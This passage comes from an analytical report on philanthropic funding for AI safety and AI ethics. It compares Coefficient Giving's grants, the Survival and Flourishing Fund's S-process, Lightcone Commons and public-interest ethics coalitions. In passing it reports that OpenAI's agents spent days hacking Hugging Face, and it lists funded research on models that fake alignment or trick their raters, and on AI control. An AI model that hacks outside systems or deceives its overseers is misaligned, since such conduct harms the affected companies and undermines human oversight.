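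Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that foundations are well placed to take such risks because, unlike governments and businesses, they don't answer to voters or shareholders. That freedom also means that few people can stop a foundation that keeps making bad bets. Hits-based philanthropy also gives individuals a lot of power. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, explained that it relies on judgement calls, and that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to the views of its leaders and programme officers.

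Open Philanthropy's early AI grants were small by its present standards. By October 2016 they totalled about $7.5 million, including $5.5 million for a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

Its favourite example of a hit is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that began as a student side project. Open Philanthropy gave the project $250,000 in 2019. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains about 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

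This is a good result for $250,000, though later grants helped to pay for the growth. The 80% figure overstates the program's effect, because MATS admits only 4% to 7% of applicants and many of those admitted would have entered the field without it. A success picked out afterwards also can't show how often such bets succeed, since that depends on how many equally promising student projects failed.

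Hits-based giving fits awkwardly with the way the foundation has traditionally set budgets. Berger described that method as equalising marginal value, the good done by the next dollar given. If another dollar for AI would do more good than another dollar for malaria, the foundation should move money to AI until the next dollar does equal good in either cause. But several of its best grants went to organisations that didn't exist until its staff recruited a founder, so a comparison of available grants would have missed them. Berger now wants staff to spend less effort comparing marginal dollars and more on building what is missing.

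### The 2025 request for proposals

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word summary. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million, for anything from computing costs to a new research organisation.

The call named 21 research areas in five groups. Open Philanthropy marked eight as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for three others. The table sorts the areas by the rule used above for the 2015 grants.

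| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar | Controllability | Value alignment | Mixed or general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress-testing models and safeguards | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency of models | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust based on theory | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 5 |

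Controllability is the largest category. It includes all seven areas on transparency (also called interpretability), along with tests of monitoring systems, methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and ways to estimate how often a model will misbehave in rare situations. The three alignment areas are training methods that might prevent models from acquiring bad goals, research on whether models have stable values, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

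One of the five mixed or general areas is conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI. The other four combine control with alignment: tests of existing alignment methods, experiments on models that only pretend to share their developers' goals, research on models that trick their human raters, and theory about why training produces the behaviour it does. Even if all four counted as alignment, controllability would have nearly twice as many areas as alignment.

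Open Philanthropy explained its choices by saying it wanted techniques that would keep AI systems of roughly human ability under human control, and techniques that would still work as AI became far more capable. It expected many current methods to fail with more capable systems because they rely on the AI being unable to outwit people. Yet the area aimed most directly at superintelligence was one of the three with a high bar. This caution may be because novel ideas of this kind are hard to judge and most will be wrong, but one might expect a hits-based funder to welcome them.

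None of the 21 areas concerned fairness, privacy, employment or legal responsibility. Open Philanthropy had a separate call for work on AI governance, but the technical call was for research on how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals that nobody gave them. That doesn't cover discrimination by hiring software, which can occur even when the software does what its owner asked.

The foundation acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew well, and did not present it as a ranking of the most important research. Such a bias can reinforce itself if experts in controllability write a call for controllability research, the grants pay to train more such experts, and some of them become the next evaluators.

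### From $168 million to $1 billion

The call helped raise Coefficient's funding for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Berger explained that more capable models had made safety experiments more productive, and that a shortage of money and people, rather than ideas, was now holding the field back. In terms of the 2016 test, AI safety had become more tractable.

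The wider total, which covers technical safety, security and field-building, rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, and it expects the total for 2026 to pass $1 billion. If the technical figures use the same definitions as these totals, technical safety's share grew from 27% in 2024 to 45% in 2025.

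The foundation had not expected growth on this scale. In March 2026 Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff busy founding new organisations would have less time to expand existing ones.

Two of Coefficient's largest recent grants are for Redwood Research and Epoch AI. Redwood is due to receive more than $70 million over two years and works mainly on controllability, including AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if its goals may be bad. Its chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Epoch's grant is $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years. It will roughly triple Epoch's capacity and add research on the economics of AI, which belongs partly under ethical impact.

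Checking the totals against Coefficient's public database gives different answers, as the 2025 figures given earlier show. Manifund's count is the highest because it adds a whole fund for global catastrophic risks to the main AI fund, although some of the added grants may have little to do with AI.

Entries also appear late and change. In the second half of September 2026 the catastrophic-risks fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants. By November the two funds together listed about $287 million for 2026, less than Coefficient had committed in August alone, and the Redwood grant was among those missing. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, several legal bodies award the grants, including a public charity, the Good Ventures Foundation and a separate "action fund". A count based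 on one body's records will therefore be incomplete.

### Why Coefficient sped up

Coefficient is hurrying mainly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. As evidence, the head of its AI grantmaking cited the views of many experts, rapid progress in AI's abilities, the AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using the systems. Berger, who had worked mostly on global health, at first doubted that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. Every year he half expected progress to slow down, but it didn't. He also cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, but noted that extrapolating recent trends is also how financial bubbles form.

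AI's progress since 2016 has made short timelines much more plausible, but short timelines favour only grants that produce results quickly. The 2025 call acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques. If transformative AI is two years away, the last year of Epoch's three-year grant will come too late to help anyone prepare for it. Coefficient hedges by having one team plan for transformative AI within a few years while its other teams work on a range of timelines.

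A further reason is that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. For example, after FAR.AI, a research group in Berkeley, secured more than $30 million in 2025, it planned to take a year to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

Money can't speed up every part of the process, though. Coefficient reports that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out, and it encourages grantees to pay higher salaries. Higher pay will add researchers to the field if it draws people out of AI companies or other fields, but if safety organisations mostly hire from one another, Coefficient will pay more for the same work.

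Coefficient also expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported Berger's prediction that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so, and its co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If the money arrives, it will do more good in a field that already has strong organisations.

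If it doesn't, organisations that expanded in the hope of more will have to shrink. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on a draft relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Such a crash would hurt new donors and, Chen suspects, existing ones such as Moskovitz, whose wealth also depends heavily on AI. Another commenter replied that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. The crash would still hurt researchers whom donors had persuaded to change careers.

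The argument from future donors also applies to causes other than AI. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, used it to justify faster spending on global health, including $2 billion for malaria. Because it is a reason to spend sooner on everything, it doesn't help to choose between controllability, alignment and ethics.

### A $160 million bet on alignment

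Coefficient's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new organisation, for a kind of work for which the 2025 call had set a high bar. Resolution aims for "higher-confidence alignment", which means having rigorous, ideally mathematical, reasons to believe that a system will behave as intended. It is to receive $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well it recruits and how much computing it needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The full amount would slightly exceed everything Coefficient gave to technical AI safety in 2025.

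Resolution's case follows the 2016 test fairly closely. It argues that the problem is important because superintelligence may come within a few years and would be dangerous. It also argues that alignment theory is neglected, at least compared with AI developers' own research. Academics and small nonprofits work on the theory slowly and with little money, while the developers have far more capital and get results faster. Karnofsky described a different kind of neglect in 2016, when hardly anyone paid for safety research. By 2026 Coefficient alone was spending hundreds of millions of dollars, so Resolution judges neglect by comparing the field with AI developers.

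Resolution makes a new argument for tractability. It believes the best AI systems can now make real progress in theoretical research, so a team with enough computing power could automate part of the work. It prefers theory because there are more ways to tell whether a theoretical result is correct. Researchers can check a proof, but a model can score higher on an experimental test without becoming safer.

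A correct proof still depends on its assumptions, as the Future of Life Institute's priorities document pointed out in 2015. An AI system might help prove that a training method works under certain conditions, but people would still need to establish that real systems meet those conditions. Resolution plans small and medium-sized experiments as well as theory, and the experiments should help people check this.

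The grant is designed to limit the possible loss. If Resolution can't hire enough good people, Coefficient can keep up to $52 million. Part of the base sum is for regranting to alignment researchers elsewhere. Resolution will also pay well above the usual rates for nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. Its hiring results should show whether higher pay can bring top researchers into alignment.

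It will be harder to judge whether the grant has succeeded. Resolution promises either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why it is hard. A well-supported negative result would be valuable, since it could warn developers not to proceed. But almost any outcome could be described as progress or as evidence of difficulty, so Coefficient would need a stricter definition of success to decide whether a second grant was worthwhile.

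The speed also breaks sharply with the foundation's 2016 principles. Karnofsky wanted it to seek a lot of advice and reflect at length before making major grants, because well-meant work on AI could easily do harm. He also insisted that technical experts have a large role in its decisions. Six weeks may be enough to assess a respected researcher's plan, but it leaves outside critics little time to find flaws in it.

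### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, and many other organisations rely on it heavily. Manifund estimates that Coefficient accounted for about 72% of AI safety giving by 13 funders in 2025, and accounts for 54% of what they expect to give in 2026. These shares are rough because Manifund has no 2025 figure for two of the funders, counts some money twice, and leaves out governments and most company spending. The fall to 54% also depends on large sums that the OpenAI Foundation and others have yet to pay out. Moskovitz's money supports some of the other funders too, so there is less variety among donors than among funding organisations.

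Such concentration magnifies mistakes, because if Coefficient's staff undervalue a line of research, nobody else may be able to fund it at the same scale. Grantees may also hesitate to criticise the foundation, or may shape their plans to suit it. A grantee that gets most of its budget from one funder could collapse if that funder changes strategy.

Coefficient has partly addressed this by recruiting other donors. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before and about a fifth of its giving across all causes. More donors now share the cost, but Coefficient's staff still recommend the grants. Berger has also warned colleagues against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" and argued that a funder should back any proposal that is good enough, even if it doesn't fit the funder's own plan.

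Grantees can protect themselves better by finding several funders. FAR.AI argues that having a variety of funders helps it stay independent and survive changes in funding. Besides Coefficient, its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Diversifying can therefore mean taking money from the industry whose products a group is supposed to examine.

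### Policy influence and shares in AI companies

In 2016 Karnofsky thought regulating AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. He worried that if Open Philanthropy paid people to study misuse, they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible and might provoke bad regulation. Coefficient now has a programme on AI policy in Washington, and critics have made a similar complaint about the groups it funds.

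Bass (2026) made the harshest version of this criticism in a social media post. Bass alleges that the Good Ventures Foundation holds Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and that these make up most of its portfolio. Bass says the foundation funds journalism about AI's dangers and the organisations behind METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Bass argues that these groups can't judge Anthropic independently because their funding depends on the company's success, and that together they push for regulation that would benefit it.

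Bass's figures are unconfirmed, and a shared source of money doesn't prove that anyone softened an evaluation or exaggerated a risk. To show that, Bass would need examples of findings that changed to suit the funder. Describing METR as "on Anthropic's payroll" also goes well beyond the indirect chain of shares and grants that Bass lays out.

The conflict of interest exists even if everyone acts in good faith. Stan makes the more modest point that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Redwood, for example, helped investigate OpenAI's agents while relying on a funder that expects much of philanthropy's future growth to come from fortunes made in AI. A researcher in that position may be honest, but the public has a reason to want investigators with other sources of money.

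The donors' politics are another source of distrust. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, describes Moskovitz and Tuna as notable supporters of Democratic candidates. Their political donations are personal rather than Coefficient grants, but they make it easier for opponents to dismiss the research Coefficient funds as partisan.

Coefficient Giving's guidance requires staff to get approval before accepting outside payments and to disclose gifts worth more than $50. Coefficient made its most substantial reply to concerns about conflicts of interest in October 2026. Instead of making grants, it sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and it promised to give any shares it receives this way to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI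 and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will, by default, keep a financial interest in the companies, so that Coefficient's AI policy work remains credibly independent.

According to Manifund, Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Nobody knows what the shares will eventually be worth, and the charity warned that the gift would produce no cash for some time.

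The arrangement removes the temptation for Coefficient to fund a safety company, support rules that require customers to buy the company's products, and then profit from the shares. But the promise covers only shares from Coefficient's own investments from now on, so it would not require Good Ventures to dispose of the Anthropic shares it already held, which are the ones Bass objects to. The phrase "by default" also allows exceptions.

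Coefficient may keep an indirect interest even in the shares it gives away. It is a major supporter of the Against Malaria Foundation and contributed $212 million to a $276 million grant in August 2026 (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If the shares do well, the charity will need less from Coefficient, which can then spend the difference elsewhere. This is a much weaker incentive than owning the shares, and Coefficient could weaken it further by promising not to cut its malaria grants when the shares rise.

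## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: dividing money among evaluators who disagree

Coefficient Giving's permanent staff choose its grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn has funded since 2019, recruits about a dozen part-time evaluators for each round and expects them to disagree. It uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", to turn their disagreements into grants.

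### How the S-process works

Evaluators in the S-process draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good each further dollar would do, instead of proposing a grant size. The curve normally slopes downward, since a group's first $100,000 may pay for its main researcher and its tenth $100,000 may pay for something it could do without.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the other steps. Evaluators discuss the applications and adjust their curves as they change their minds. The funder draws a second set of curves showing the value of deferring to each evaluator. Software then simulates where the money would go. In essence, the funder's curves determine how much each evaluator directs, and each dollar an evaluator directs goes to the applicant with the highest remaining marginal value on that evaluator's curves. Finally,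 the funder can adjust the amounts by hand.

Suppose two evaluators, Ada and Ben, have $600,000 to divide among three applicants. A legal team wants to establish who is liable when an AI system injures someone, a laboratory wants to test whether people can switch off AI agents, and a third group is building systems that learn what people value. Ada and Ben score each successive $100,000:

| Applicant | Kind of work | Ada's scores | Ben's scores |
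|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Ethical impact | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 7, 6 |
| Off-switch tests | Technical controllability | 10, 8, 6 | 7, 5, 3 |
| Learning values | Value alignment | 9, 7, 5 | 5, 3, 1 |

If the funder trusts them equally, Ada and Ben take turns directing $100,000 at a time, up to $300,000 each. Ada funds the off-switch tests (10), then the values project (9), then the off-switch tests again (8). Ben puts all three of his shares into liability (8, 7, 6). The liability team gets the largest grant, $300,000, even though Ada considers its project worthless. The off-switch laboratory gets $200,000 and the values project gets $100,000.

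Ben is partly relying on Ada. He scores the first $100,000 for the off-switch tests at 7, above the third $100,000 for liability, and would have given the tests that money if Ada hadn't already.

If the software instead averages their scores, the six highest averages are 8.5, 7, 6.5, 5, 4.5 and 4, which give the laboratory $300,000, the values project $200,000 and the liability team $100,000. The fund uses this method for part of its money, through a simulated evaluator called the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The result depends just as much on how far the funder trusts each evaluator. If Ada directs $400,000 and Ben $200,000, each applicant gets $200,000.

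Something similar happens in real rounds. In 2025 the fund recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Three evaluators in one group recommended $1,561,000 of that, while six in another group recommended only the remaining $46,000. FAR.AI got most of its $919,000 from the simulated average evaluator, which suggests fairly broad support.

Like regranting, the S-process therefore suits unusual projects. It also shows where extra money would go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists grants for other donors to consider, based partly on a simulation with another $5 million in the budget.

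The drawback is that, among a dozen evaluators, the one who likes a project most may be the one who overestimates it most. Discussion can correct this, but only if that evaluator listens. Some evaluators also have a stake in the results. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were both evaluators in 2025, although almost all of the institute's money came from a group that neither belonged to.

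### Three tracks and $63 million

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its evaluators into three tracks. Under its 2026 guidance, the Main Track was to have six evaluators, and the Freedom and Fairness tracks three each. The Main Track was for anything that supports humanity's survival and flourishing. The Freedom Track was meant to prevent AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or elsewhere, and to support uses of AI that make people freer. The Fairness Track was about how AI could "empower the disempowered" instead of benefiting a privileged few.

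The Freedom and Fairness tracks both correspond most closely to ethical impact. Neither controllability nor value alignment has a track of its own.

The table compares the fund's estimates with what each track's evaluators recommended, in millions of dollars. Manifund took the 2026 results from the fund's website on October 15. By then, the fund had lowered the total by about $1.4 million since announcing it two weeks earlier.

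| Track | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Simulated average evaluator | None | 3.58 | None | 10.40 |
| Total | 10–20 | 34.33 | 14–28 | 63.13 |

The 2026 total paid for 115 grants. It was more than twice the top of the estimated range, but less than half of Coefficient's grant to Resolution. Every main round from late 2022 to 2024 also exceeded its estimate, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

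Tallinn contributed $34.10 million in 2026, almost exactly the total for 2025. The growth came from Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who contributed $29.03 million.

The table's totals are grouped by who recommended the grants, not by what the grants were for, so they don't show a huge shift toward research on freedom. Every evaluator could assess every eligible application. If the round had the planned number of evaluators, those in the Freedom Track directed an average of about $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million in the Main Track. The most likely explanation is that the funders wanted to defer to the three Freedom Track evaluators, whatever they chose to support.

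The 2025 figures show how little the track names reveal. The fund also sorted that year's recommendations by which tracks the applicants had flagged:

- Applications that flagged neither specialised track received $18.91 million.
- Applications that flagged both received $10.71 million.
- Applications that flagged only fairness received $3.60 million.
- Applications that flagged only freedom received $1.11 million.

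Fairness evaluators recommended $1.80 million, but applications that mentioned fairness received $14.31 million in total. The fund warned that evaluators had crossed track boundaries so often that the division into tracks was less meaningful. Fairness evaluators recommended $170,000 each for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell, which does ethical-impact work, and FAR.AI, which does technical safety research.

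These records don't reliably show how the money was split among ethics, controllability and alignment, because most of the grants are for "general support". Some of the money also goes to causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside breakdown, put AI's share of the 2025 round at about $29 million and biosecurity's at about $2.5 million, with the rest going to causes such as fertility, longevity and forecasting.

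### What Tallinn wanted to fund

Tallinn published a list of priorities, which evaluators could weigh as they liked. The list begins with ways to restrict AI: certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with a veto, and off-switches. It also includes positive uses of AI, such as healthcare and tools that help people think, as well as "positive moralities", safety specifications and controls built into hardware.

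This list includes all three kinds of work. Liability laws and veto committees fall under ethical impact, off-switches and hardware controls fall under controllability, and positive moralities are closest to value alignment. But the emphasis on restriction differs greatly from Holden Karnofsky's 2016 view that regulating AI would probably be unhelpful. A funder who wants AI companies to slow down has good reason to pay for law and policy as well as laboratory research.

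Tallinn can direct money to a particular kind of work more reliably through a separate round than through a track. In 2024 the fund held a round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are mechanisms in AI chips that could enforce rules on how people use the chips. It distributed $4.1 million, slightly above the estimated $1 million to $4 million. Because only proposals on that subject were eligible, the evaluators couldn't move the money to other work.

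### The disputes of 2026

In the 2026 round, the fund's operator, Survival and Flourishing Corp, would not process certain grants that some evaluators wanted. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted in September that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". Some applications that evaluators had recommended did not go ahead.

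The company said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. One of the year's evaluators wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the fund had tried out confusing eligibility rules, some meant to limit the share of "advocacy" projects. Another evaluator, commenting on the post, said the fund had asked for silence on the most worrying issue until it settled its policy in September.

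The S-process works well when evaluators disagree about how useful a project is, but much worse when they disagree about whether it does harm. In the example above, Ada's zero doesn't cancel Ben's 8. If she thought the liability project was dangerous, she would have to persuade Ben to lower his scores or the funder to step in. A funder is entitled to refuse grants it considers harmful, but it should tell evaluators its rules for doing so before they start work.

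The fund set up an advisory panel of nine outside organisations to give opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain. According to the operator, the panel has no decision-making power, and earlier messages describing it as able to approve or veto grants were wrong.

The four members named publicly are the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, the Foundation for American Innovation and CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. All but CHAI are named among the fund's 2025 grantees. These organisations know the field well, but they may also be judging their competitors for the next round's money. Even an advisory vote can hurt an applicant if the funder is already hesitating, so it would help to publish the opinions, or at least the names of the other five members.

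The fund withdrew another recommendation after announcing the results. In 2025 it had recommended $258,000 for research by John Wentworth, who works on alignment, with support from both the Main and Freedom tracks. On October 3 it said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", and gave these as its reason for the withdrawal. Wentworth had already received an early grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended money.

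### Curves that don't match opinions

*SFF is very suboptimal* also criticized how the evaluations were run. The fund had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. The software had many bugs, and the applications were so long that the author probably read none in full. Evaluators often relied on AI summaries instead.

A more basic complaint was that some curves didn't express what the evaluators believed. One experienced evaluator had drawn curves on which money beyond $1.7 million had no value for any applicant, and changed some of them after the author objected. A commenter, possibly the same evaluator, thought the original figures made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the criticism. The author also suspected that many evaluators misunderstood the settings for matching pledges, in which the fund promises money if other donors give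 too.

Errors like these are serious because the software applies the curves exactly as entered. If Ada forgets to raise a zero, the simulation will send her money elsewhere.

The operator disputed parts of the account. It said that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals, that they could divide the work between them, and that a shorter application form would attract more careless proposals. It accepted that the software was not consistently good enough. Despite the critique's harsh title, the critic was fairly favourable about the grants themselves, guessing that they achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. The critic also praised the fund for following its funders' views without giving anyone too much power.

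### Regranting and Lightcone Commons

Regranting is the most obvious alternative to the main S-process round, which takes about five months from the application deadline to a decision. Manifund has offered regranting since 2023. It publishes its proposals and can complete a grant within days.

By November 1, 2026, Manifund had moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects that year, an average of roughly $42,000. The average recommendation in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round was about $549,000. A mistake loses less money at Manifund's scale, so it makes sense to accept less scrutiny. Alongside its small independent budgets, the platform also hosts a larger fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which made $2.77 million of grants through its Manifund account over the same period.

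The Survival and Flourishing Fund has its own version of regranting. About 40 people can approve "speculation grants" without waiting for the main round, and their combined budget of about $20 million is well above what Manifund has distributed this year. They approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. Applicants normally need a speculation grant to be sure of a place in the main round, so these grants also help filter its applicants.

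Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to keep the S-process's competing evaluators while making applications shorter and decisions faster. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, helped develop the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software and was recommended $1.3 million by the fund in 2025. According to the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, funders and evaluators each enter a "funding order", the sequence in which they would like projects to receive money. Deciding which grant should come next may be easier than drawing a curve, although evaluators still have to judge when a project has enough money.

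Lightcone Commons also tackles the problem of Ben relying on Ada. Donors often prefer to let others pay first for a project that everyone likes, because that leaves more money for their own favourites. Under its rule, funders who want the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one is giving $10 million, another is giving $5 million and both want a $300,000 project, they pay $200,000 and $100,000. The rule works best if funders are honest, because they can still avoid paying for a popular project by ranking it lower than they otherwise would.

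Funders can see the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. They pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with discounts for large sums. Lightcone keeps 3%, and 2% goes to the evaluators whose advice the funders follow. An evaluator who directs $3 million would earn $60,000 at the standard rate. That pays for careful work, but evaluators earn it by persuading funders, whether or not the grants turn out well years later.

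Manifund reported that the first round was likely to distribute about $45 million, up from a forecast of $15 million to $25 million. Lightcone had decided the grants by November and hopes to hold a round every month. Tallinn and Moskovitz are among its funders, so applicants gain another set of judges more than an independent source of money.

### Judging a system by its successes

Supporters of quick, independent grants can argue that a few individuals spotted Timaeus, a promising controllability project, before larger funders did. The research group studies how the internal structure of neural networks develops during training. Regranters on Manifund backed its founders in 2023, when the group was just starting, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000 for it two years later.

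The later recommendation is only weak evidence that the early grant was good. It shows that other grantmakers liked Timaeus, but not that its research had made any AI system safer. Early money also helps a group publish papers and make contacts that attract later money, even if another group would have used the early money better. Timaeus might also have found another first donor if it hadn't received this grant.

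The fund's evaluators were also divided over Timaeus. Of the $276,000 they recommended, $195,000 came from the three Freedom evaluators, $80,000 from the six in the Main Track, and $1,000 from the simulated average evaluator. The fund offered $206,000 of the total as a matching pledge, which Timaeus could collect only if other donors contributed.

A fairer test would follow every early grant, including the disappointing ones. Speculation grants allow a rough version of this test, because the slower S-process later assesses most of the same applicants. In 2025, seven organisations had received more in speculation grants than the full round recommended for them, by a total of $590,000. That is about 9% of the $6.7 million in speculation grants paid to recommended organisations, so the quick grants mostly stayed within the amounts the slower process recommended.

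This comparison makes the speculation grants look too good, however, because it leaves out applicants that the full round rejected. The 2025 round received about 120 proposals and recommended only 88 grants. Since nearly all the proposals in past rounds had received a speculation grant, roughly 30 applicants may have received one in 2025 and then nothing more. Even when the two processes agree, both may be wrong in the same way, since both depend on people whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers trust.

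## Public-interest foundations and the case for funding ethics

The Survival and Flourishing Fund devotes one of its three tracks to fairness. Several older American foundations start from the same concern about who benefits from AI and who decides how people use it. They mostly fund work on AI's ethical impact, and they rarely justify it by estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

### The 2017 fund

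In January 2017 Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund (Omidyar Network, 2017). The firm and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation added $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta $1 million each.

This was a lot of money at the time, more than twice the Centre for Effective Altruism's guess of $10.5 million for that year's spending on existential risk from AI. The fund's money was a commitment with no stated end date, so it can't be compared directly with one year's spending, but ethics was clearly not underfunded relative to existential risk in 2017.

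The donors argued that algorithms already affected the news people saw, the loans they could get and the jobs they did, often without their knowing. They therefore wanted social scientists, philosophers, faith leaders, economists and lawyers to have a say in shaping AI, along with engineers and companies. Jonathan Zittrain, a co-founder of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, worried more specifically that judgement was moving from people to machines and that big decisions might escape human understanding and accountability. People who work on controllability have much the same worry, but they look for a technical remedy, while the fund looked mainly to institutions.

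This is a good argument about questions of value, such as how many mistakes a court should tolerate from software that predicts reoffending. It is less helpful for finding those mistakes, where engineers do know more. It also gives a donor no way to choose between courts, newsfeeds and self-driving cars.

MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* describes the fund's first round, in which the Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center received $5.9 million for work on media quality, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles. The fund was meant to bring in more voices, but 78% of the money in this round went to these two centres in the same city. Under the launch plan, both had seats on the board that awarded the money, though the donors had openly named them as "anchor" institutions from the start.

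Seven other organisations shared $1.7 million. AI Now, a New York research group, studied bias and data collection in existing infrastructure and healthcare. Access Now, a digital rights group, worked on guidance for Europe's new data protection law. Data & Society studied the human labour behind supposedly automatic systems, and groups in Hong Kong and Rio de Janeiro extended the work to Asia and Latin America. Two of the seven grants funded work close to controllability. A Cambridge centre brought lawyers and engineers together to work on interpretability, and FAT ML, a network of researchers, held a conference on technical methods for making machine learning fair and accountable.

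### From $200 million to $500 million

On November 1, 2023, ten foundations announced more than $200 million in funding for AI in the public interest, in support of priorities set out by Kamala Harris, then US vice president. The priorities were democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, transparency and accountability, and international rules.

The foundations described the money differently. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) says they are "collectively contributing" it. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says they already "have $200 million invested in this field", and MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* says they are "already investing" it. At least some of the pledge was therefore money they were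 giving anyway.

Six of the ten (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard) founded Humanity AI in October 2025 with the Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) puts the commitment at $500 million over five years. Adding this to the 2023 pledge could count some grants twice.

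Each foundation makes "aligned" grants from its own budget, and a pooled fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors makes grants for the coalition. The founders didn't announce how the $500 million would be divided between the two. By September 2026 the pooled fund had announced about $18 million, or 3.6% of the total, so most of the money will presumably go to aligned grants. The founders promised "new investments", but an outsider can't easily tell whether Mellon, for example, would have made a given university grant without the coalition.

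Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. This comparison is rough because neither figure measures actual spending and they cover very different work. But the ethics coalition would be far behind even if the ratio were well off, whereas ethics funders were ahead in 2017.

### What Humanity AI pays for

Each founder promised to make grants in at least one of five areas. The aims in the table combine the descriptions that Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation gave at the launch.

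| Area | Aim | Eligible in the 2026 open call |
|---|---|---|
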